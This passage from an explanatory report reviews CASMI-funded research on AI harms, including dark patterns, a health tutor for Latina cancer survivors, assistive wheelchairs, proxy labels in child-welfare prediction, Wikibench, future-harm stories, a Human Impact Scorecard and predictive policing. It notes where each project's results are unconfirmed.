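These complaints reflect how feeds seem to users. The researchers couldn't see the platforms' software, so they couldn't tell whether a button really had no effect. The study's connection to the CASMI grant is unconfirmed, although Chancellor co-wrote the study and the workshops took place during the grant period.

It is unconfirmed whether Chancellor's team built the safer recommendation system she promised, and there is no known evaluation of one. The workshop designs are the closest thing to it so far. They could guide a developer, but someone would still have to test whether the extra controls make people feel better.

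### Dark patterns

Many workshop participants believed that companies deliberately design feeds to hold their attention at the expense of their well-being. If a company made its controls confusing for that purpose, they would be dark patterns, which are interface designs that interfere with people's decisions and impair their autonomy. One example is a cookie notice that has a large "Accept" button but requires three more clicks to refuse. David Choffnes and Christo Wilson of Northeastern University set out to study dark patterns in consumer electronics and other software that uses AI.

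AI could make dark patterns harder to catch. If every visitor sees the same cookie notice, an investigator needs to inspect it only once. But an AI shopping assistant might learn that one customer gives in after a third reminder and another buys more late at night, and treat them differently. Each message could look harmless on its own, so an investigator would have to compare many accounts over time to find the pattern.

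According to Northwestern Engineering, the team planned to identify new classes of dark patterns, measure how common they are, and run user studies on how people perceive them and what harm they might do. For the measurements, it would build "ground-truth" data sets of real interfaces with each dark pattern correctly labelled. Other researchers could use these to test software that detects dark patterns automatically.

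CASMI's news archive has no item about the project. It is unconfirmed whether the team published the data sets or the user studies, so the number of participants is also unknown.

### A tutor for cancer survivors

Chancellor's participants were mostly well educated, but some still found medical information confusing. Francisco Iacobelli, of Northeastern Illinois University and Northwestern, works with people who are likely to find it much harder to understand. In May 2023 CASMI reported that his team was creating an intelligent tutoring system to help Latina breast cancer survivors with low literacy understand their health.

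An intelligent tutoring system is software that adapts its teaching to each learner. It might explain aloud why a patient should keep taking a drug after surgery, ask her a question about it, and try a simpler explanation if she gets the answer wrong. The question matters because a patient can find an explanation clear and friendly and still misunderstand it. A good trial would therefore measure what patients understood as well as whether they liked the tutor.

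CASMI's summary describes a system still in development and doesn't report the number of participants or any results. Whether the tutor improved anyone's understanding is unconfirmed.

### Describing a situation to a machine

Advice can also fail because it comes at the wrong moment. Alshurafa told Northwestern University that someone shopping for groceries with their children probably won't stop to read a message about stress. A phone can record the time and its location, but it has no sensor that detects whether its owner is too busy. Haoqi Zhang and Darren Gergle's project at Northwestern aims to give designers tools for describing human situations in terms of the data a machine has.

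The project's own example is finding an appropriate place for a child to ride a bicycle. Maps don't have a category for this, so a designer must first break the idea down into smooth ground, enough room and no moving cars, then find data that can stand in for each. A first rule might be "a paved area that is not a road or a car park, in daylight and dry weather". The table applies this rule to four imaginary places on a dry afternoon.

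| Place | Rule's answer | Parent's likely answer | What the rule leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide path in a park | Suitable | Suitable | Nothing important |
| Paths in a cemetery | Suitable | Unsuitable | Respect for mourners |
| School playground during lessons | Suitable | Unsuitable | School hours |
| Empty office car park on a Sunday | Unsuitable | Possibly suitable | Whether cars are using it |

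The designer knew all these things but did not think to write them down. Trying the rule on real places shows the designer what is missing, and they can then exclude cemeteries and add school hours. Some mistakes matter much more than others. If the rule misses an empty car park, a family loses one possible place to ride, but a rule that admitted car parks at any hour could send a child among moving cars. Families in areas with poor map data would also get fewer or worse suggestions. Northwestern Engineering lists unequal access, safety and privacy among the concerns the project is meant to address.

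When CASMI wrote about this research in October 2023, the aim was still to help designers form "rich and accurate" descriptions of real situations. In May 2024, it reported Zhang's view that computer scientists should consider the value of an activity itself, such as being a good friend, as well as whether an action achieves a goal. For instance, if two parks are equally safe, a parent might prefer the farther one because they can ride alongside their child there. CASMI's summaries don't include participants or test results, so it is unconfirmed how much the tools help designers.

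### Assistive robots

Brenna Argall's project at Northwestern, "Formal Specifications for Assistive Robotics", requires even more exact descriptions. A formal specification states what a system must do in mathematical or logical terms, precisely enough for engineers to check a design against it. "The wheelchair must be safe" is too vague to check. A specification might instead require a powered wheelchair to stop within 0.4 seconds whenever an obstacle is 0.5 metres away. If the chair's top speed is 1 metre per second, it can travel at most 0.4 metres before it stops, which leaves a gap of 0.1 metres. This proves that the chair won't hit a stationary obstacle, provided that the sensors detect it in time and the brakes work as described.

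The same rule would also keep the user from pulling up to a table, so the specification needs an exception for things the user wants to approach, and the chair needs a way to identify them. For a person who can't work a joystick, where they look is one possible signal. But people also look at things they don't want to move towards, so a chair that followed every glance would be dangerous.

In June 2023 CASMI reported that its researchers had tracked the gaze of 11 people with disabilities. They concluded that designers can probably make assistive devices that allow smoother control. The study is probably Argall's, because no other CASMI project is about assistive devices, but CASMI's summary doesn't mention her or her project.

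Eleven people can't represent the full range of disabilities, some of which affect eye movement. The result is a good reason to develop gaze control further, but a designer would need separate tests to learn whether it is safe in a moving wheelchair. CASMI's description of the PRIME projects gives only the title and leader of Argall's project, so it is unclear what specifications her team wrote and whether any cover gaze control.

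## What did the projects on decisions and on measuring harm find?

The remaining five projects are about decisions that affect other people, such as which families a social worker investigates, and ways to measure the harm an AI system does. Kenneth Holstein's team at Carnegie Mellon University produced most of the evidence, which showed that a model can predict an official record well and still give bad advice about what the record is supposed to measure. The other teams mostly produced methods for imagining, scoring and preventing harm, and much less is known about how well those methods work.

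### Proxy labels in social work

Holstein's project concerns social work, where an agency might use a model to help decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. Much abuse is never discovered, so developers can't train the model to predict abuse itself. Instead, they train it to predict a "proxy label", such as whether the child later entered foster care.

In a hypothetical example, an agency receives reports about 1,000 children. Of these, 200 are being abused, but 40% of cases never get into the records, which show only 120. A model that predicted the records perfectly would score 100% when tested against them but miss 80 abused children. It would also underestimate risk. Among children whose true risk is 50%, only 30% would have a recorded case, so the model would estimate their risk at 30%. If the agency investigates only when the estimated risk is above 40%, it will not visit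 these children.

If the records miss the same share of abuse in every family, the model still ranks families in the right order, and the agency can lower its threshold. But if the records capture 90% of abuse in families that use public services and only 30% in other families, the ranking can be wrong. A child in the first group with a true risk of 30% would get a score of 27%, and a child in the second with a true risk of 60% would get 18%, so the agency would visit the child at lower risk first.

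Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, describe five ways in which a proxy can mislead:

- Measurement error: the record differs from the outcome of interest, as in the example.
- Intervention effects: the decision changes the outcome. If a visit stops the abuse, a dangerous family looks safe in the data.
- Selective labels: some outcomes are visible only after one of the possible decisions. The agency can't learn whether an investigation would have led to foster care if it never investigated.
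- Selection bias: past decision-makers treated some groups differently, so the data contain too many or too few of their outcomes.
- Confounding: something missing from the data, such as what a caller said on the phone, influenced both the decision and the outcome.

The team then reviewed 72 experiments on how people make decisions with AI. In 66 of them, the researchers treated the proxy as the true outcome, assumed that the person and the model had the same information, and ignored any effect of the decision on the outcome. None of the 72 tested such effects or several biases at once. This gap is serious because such experiments usually count a person as wrong whenever their judgment differs from the recorded outcome. A social worker who rightly distrusts a flawed model would appear to have an irrational dislike of algorithms.

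Guerdan and colleagues recommend several checks. An agency can test whether a model trained on one proxy also predicts others, such as hospitalization. It can also imagine a model that predicts the record perfectly and ask what concerns would remain, a thought experiment that Alexandra Chouldechova, one of Holstein's co-investigators, proposed with colleagues in 2018.

### Correcting for flawed records

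The same four researchers also tried to correct for these problems in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023). They began with a well-known algorithm that used the cost of care as a proxy for medical need when selecting patients for a special care programme. Among patients outside the programme who did not have high need, 37% had costs that wrongly indicated they did. Among enrolled patients the figure was 64%, probably because closer supervision led to more treatment and higher costs. Because the error rates differ, a single correction for all patients would be wrong.

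Their method allows each decision to have its own error rates. If α is the share of non-cases that the records wrongly show as cases, and β is the share of true cases that the records miss, then:

recorded risk = (1 − β) × true risk + α × (1 − true risk)

Rearranged, this gives true risk = (recorded risk − α) / (1 − α − β). To find α and β, the researchers use "anchors", or groups whose true risk is known. Suppose the records show abuse for 10% of children who are certainly safe and 70% of children who are certainly unsafe. Then α is 0.1 and β is 0.3, and a recorded risk of 40% means a true risk of (0.4 − 0.1)/0.6, or 50%. A reliable estimate of how common abuse is overall can replace either anchor. The method builds this correction into the model's training and gives more weight to the kinds of people who rarely received the decision in question.

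The team first tested the method on simulated data, in which the true outcomes are known. The table shows how often each model, after training on 60,000 simulated cases, was right about what would happen without an intervention.

| What the model corrects for | Records miss 40% of true cases | Records are wrong 20% of the time in each direction | Records show 40% of non-cases as cases |
|---|---|---|---|
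| Nothing | 54.2% | 54.9% | 46.8% |
| Measurement error only | 61.6% | 60.5% | 60.5% |
| Effect of the decision only | 51.4% | 75.1% | 61.9% |
| Both, with estimated error rates | 69.1% | 66.6% | 64.6% |
| Both, with known error rates | 73.7% | 72.5% | 75.0% |
| Ideal model trained on true outcomes | 77.1% | 77.0% | 76.9% |

Correcting for both problems worked well when the errors were all in one direction and the team knew how common they were. Much of the advantage disappeared when the team had to estimate the error rates. When the error rates were equal in both directions, the model that did not correct for measurement error did best, because such errors pull every estimate towards 50% without moving any across it. But when the records miss 40% of true cases, a person's true risk must exceed 83% before their recorded risk exceeds 50%. An agency therefore needs to know roughly what kind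 of errors its records contain before it tries to correct them.

The team also used data from two real programmes, a lottery for public health insurance in Oregon (12,994 people) and a job-training scheme (3,212 people). Guerdan and colleagues report that models correcting for only one of the two problems also failed systematically on these data. But they had added the recording errors themselves, in the form their method assumes, so the test can't show how well the method handles errors in a real agency's records.

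The method also assumes that the data include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. That is doubtful in social work, where staff routinely act on phone calls that are not in the model's data. In April 2024 the same four researchers proposed a way to compare decision policies when the data omit such factors, according to CASMI's *Outcomes*, the center's list of papers and other results. Their approach gives a range for the difference between two policies instead of a single figure, and they checked it on synthetic data.

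CASMI lists both 2023 papers as results. They are probably the "award-winning" research on human-AI decisions that CASMI publicized in August 2023, although its summary doesn't name the papers or the prize.

### What people know and the model doesn't

Information that the model lacks can also be a reason to keep a person involved. Holstein, Maria De-Arteaga and two colleagues tested this in 2023 with an online experiment on predicting house prices. They prompted participants to think about relevant facts that the model did not have. The prompts changed how people combined those facts with the model's prediction but did not necessarily make their own predictions more accurate, and the effect depended on how much people knew about the subject. De-Arteaga and Holstein reached a similar conclusion in 2024 from two experiments, so reminding people that a model lacks relevant information doesn't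 seem to be enough to make their predictions more accurate.

Training people to use predictions may help more. In *Training Towards Critical Use* (2023), Anna Kawakami, Luke Guerdan and colleagues ran a randomized online experiment on screening reports of child maltreatment. "Critical use" means judging a prediction against knowledge that only the person using it has. This is a better goal for training than agreement with the record, because the record may be wrong. CASMI's summary describes the experiment but not its result.

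Holstein's team also worked on the question of whether an agency should build a tool at all. It interviewed 16 decision-makers in public agencies about how they choose AI systems. It then developed the *Situate AI Guidebook* (2024), a set of questions for staff to discuss before building a tool. The questions cover the tool's purpose, its legal and social consequences, the limits of the data, and who in the organization would oversee it.

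### Wikibench

Another way to deal with a bad proxy is to collect better labels. *Wikibench* (Kuo, Halfaker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that lets Wikipedia's volunteer editors build the data for evaluating AI on their site. Holstein was one of the paper's two senior authors, and UL Research Institutes paid for part of the work through CASMI, according to the acknowledgements.

Wikipedia uses AI to find damaging edits. An older labelling system, Wikilabels, assigned each edit to one volunteer, who judged it alone on a separate website. Wikibench, the newer system, lets editors label edits on the page where they already review changes. Each editor records whether the edit is damaging, whether its author acted in good faith, and whether they have low confidence in their answer. Editors also settle on a shared "primary" label. It starts as the first person's answer, and anyone can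 change it, preferably after discussion. The designers avoided a majority vote because Wikipedia's rules favour discussion over polling.

Wikibench keeps the individual labels alongside the primary one, so an evaluator can distinguish between kinds of disagreement. If editors disagree and are unsure, the edit is probably ambiguous, but if they are all confident, they probably have different standards. In one such case, an editor had split up a link. Some participants thought this broke the style guide, and others thought it made the article easier to read.

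Twelve editors used Wikibench on English Wikipedia for a week and labelled 757 edits. At least two people labelled 57% of them. After arguing about an article with too many links, the editors rewrote the project's definition of "damaging" so that it does not cover edits that make an article neither better nor worse. They also excluded edits that administrators had hidden from the public and added a warning that the data are not a representative sample of Wikipedia edits.

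To check the labels, the researchers took 33 edits that Wikibench and Wikilabels labeled differently. Five other editors, who had seen neither set of labels, discussed the edits and reached a consensus that matched Wikibench's labels more often than Wikilabels'. The test was small, but these edits were a fair way to compare the two systems.

The researchers then used the data to compare two AI models. ORES was trained on volunteers' judgments of damage, while Revert-Risk, its intended replacement, was trained on whether other editors had reverted an edit. Revert-Risk had done better in its developers' tests against the revert history, but on the Wikibench data it scored 0.79 and ORES scored 0.84. The score is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen damaging edit above a randomly chosen harmless one. Using reverts as a proxy for damage can lead to mistakes. In one case, an editor removed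 vandalism, the vandal kept reverting the repair, and Revert-Risk classed the repair as damaging.

Twelve volunteers' judgments of an unrepresentative sample are not enough to choose a model for all of Wikipedia, but the reversal is good evidence that the choice of label can determine which model looks better. A government agency would find it harder to copy the approach, since it can't count on interested volunteers to give hundreds of hours, and the families it serves may have little reason to trust the agency.

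### Writing stories about the future

New technologies have no record of past harms to learn from, so Nicholas Diakopoulos of Northwestern and Natali Helberger of the University of Amsterdam ask people to write short stories about how a technology might affect them. They want to hear from a wider range of people because, according to CASMI, research on the impact of generative AI has mostly relied on the views of developers and researchers.

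In a 2023 study with Kimon Kieslich, they asked news consumers, technology developers and content creators what harm they expected generative AI could do in the news, and how to reduce it. For *My Future with My Chatbot* (2024), 106 US citizens wrote stories, hopeful or gloomy, about personal chatbots. They also explained why the chatbots' effects mattered and how those effects related to their values.

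A story can contain details that a questionnaire would miss. For example, a participant might write about a local paper that uses AI to summarize council meetings. The software invents a quotation, no editor has time to check it, and a councillor loses an election. A reader can see several things that could have prevented the harm, such as a label on the article, a rule that editors check quotations, or a quick way to demand a correction.

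Julia Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos adapted the method to assess a law in *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024). They started from an existing classification of generative AI's effects on the media and had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, write pairs of stories, one set in a world without the transparency rules in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act and the other in a world with them. They then asked 234 people to rate the severity, plausibility and magnitude of the harm in the stories, and how far it fell on vulnerable groups. If readers rate the harm as less severe in the story with the rules, they presumably expect the law to help.

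This method makes it possible to compare rules with little effort before anyone adopts them, but GPT-4's assumptions can affect the results. The second story depends on its assumptions about whether companies obey the law and whether anyone reads the labels. A fall in the ratings could mean that the law is well designed or that the story overstates how well it would work.

Stories also can't show how likely a harm is, however many people write them. According to Northwestern Engineering, Diakopoulos and Helberger aim to help people notice possible futures now and to develop ways of evaluating AI with those in mind, rather than to predict the future. This approach is useful to a developer deciding what to test, but less so to a regulator who can address only one of two harms, because a vivid story may describe a very rare event. CASMI's summaries don't list the harms that participants described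 or say whether readers expected Article 50 to work.

### The Human Impact Scorecard

Ryan Jenkins of Cal Poly sought to quantify harm in a project on the evaluation phase of CASMI's Evaluation Framework, when an evaluator compares a system with the goals of its domain. In *Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification*, Jenkins and Nericcio (2023) propose a Human Impact Scorecard for this purpose. They thank CASMI for its support, and their suggested citation uses the title of Jenkins's CASMI project, so the scorecard clearly comes from that grant.

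The scorecard draws on the capabilities approach of the philosopher Martha Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen, who judge how well people's lives are going by what they can do and be. Jenkins and Nericcio list 12 capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason, play and relationships with others. An evaluator identifies the domain's goals, picks the capabilities that best match them and finds a measure for each. In medicine, one measure is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which counts a year in full health as one and a year in poor health as less.

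Their first example is a hospital choosing between two AI systems that detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. On their scorecard, each missed case loses the patient two QALYs and takes six hours of staff time, and each false alarm takes three hours. Suppose that for every 1,000 patients, system A misses 5 cases and raises 40 false alarms, while system B misses 10 and raises 10. Errors by system A would then lose 10 QALYs and take 150 staff hours, and errors by system B would lose 20 QALYs and take 90 hours. The hospital can see that A would save ten years of healthy life but take 60 more hours of staff time.

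Most choices are harder. In another example, one facial recognition product saves 2.1 QALYs and the other saves 1.7, but people rate their discomfort about privacy at 7 out of 10 for the first and 3 out of 10 for the second. The scorecard has no way to convert between QALYs and privacy. Jenkins and Nericcio accept this, and leave the weighing to human judgment and to separate methods for decisions with several criteria.

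A bigger problem is that the numbers would have to come from studies of what happens to people after each kind of error, and for most AI systems nobody has done those studies. The examples don't settle whether evaluators could get such numbers, because Jenkins and Nericcio call them "lightly fictionalized", although their summary describes them as real-world case studies. They hope that a non-expert could complete a scorecard within a few hours. It is unconfirmed whether anyone has tested this, validated the scores or used the scorecard to choose a real system.

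### Data-driven policing

Jenkins also worked with Duncan Purves, a philosopher at the University of Florida, on the ethics of predictive policing, which uses software to direct police patrols. In August 2023 they published an ethical framework with 63 voluntary recommendations for developers, police departments and community advocates, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Ethical Framework Aims to Reduce Bias in Data-Driven Policing* (2023). At the time, a public database listed 196 US law enforcement agencies that were using or had used predictive policing.

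The main problem the framework addresses is a feedback loop. For example, two districts might have equal crime, but one gets 60 patrols a week and the other gets 40. If officers make arrests wherever they patrol, about 60% of the arrests will be in the first district. Software that uses arrests to estimate crime will then send 60% of the patrols there again. Even if every officer behaves fairly, no one can tell from the arrest data that the districts have equal crime. Purves therefore advises developers to first consider which data to use, and not to rely on crime data alone, especially arrest data.

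Some recommendations are easy to follow. Many departments already tell officers to spend no more than 15 minutes at a time in one area, and the software could stop giving them credit for staying longer. Others, such as hiring a chief ethics officer, cost more. In 2023, the researchers were talking with a major developer about a trial of some recommendations, but whether the trial took place is unconfirmed.

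The framework most likely belongs to Hammond's CASMI project rather than Jenkins's, despite its authorship. CASMI lists Hammond as leading "Evaluation Framework Refinement in Predictive Policing", which fits the subject, and Jenkins as leading only the project on impact quantification. CASMI also hosted a two-day workshop in June 2022 where developers, police, lawyers and community groups helped refine the recommendations. But the framework came out of a four-year project that must have begun well before CASMI existed, so the center can have supported only the later part.

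Purves and Jenkins also co-wrote *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (2024). According to CASMI's summary, the technique removes racially biased features from patrol models while keeping them highly accurate. If the researchers measured accuracy against recorded crime, though, the feedback loop would make the result hard to interpret, because a fairer model could look less accurate only because it sends patrols to different places than before.

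### Human decision-making

Hammond's other project, with Jim Guszcza of Stanford, is called "The Impact of Human Decision Architecture on the Design of Intelligent Systems". CASMI gives only its title and leaders. The two men and Andrea Lynn Azzo later wrote *AI Safety: A Domain-Focused Approach to Anticipating Harm* (2024), a report on a workshop that CASMI held in June 2024 with support from the Rockefeller Foundation. Participants discussed how the benefits and harms of AI differ between industries, and how to trace harms to their sources. The report may have grown out of the project, but this is unconfirmed.
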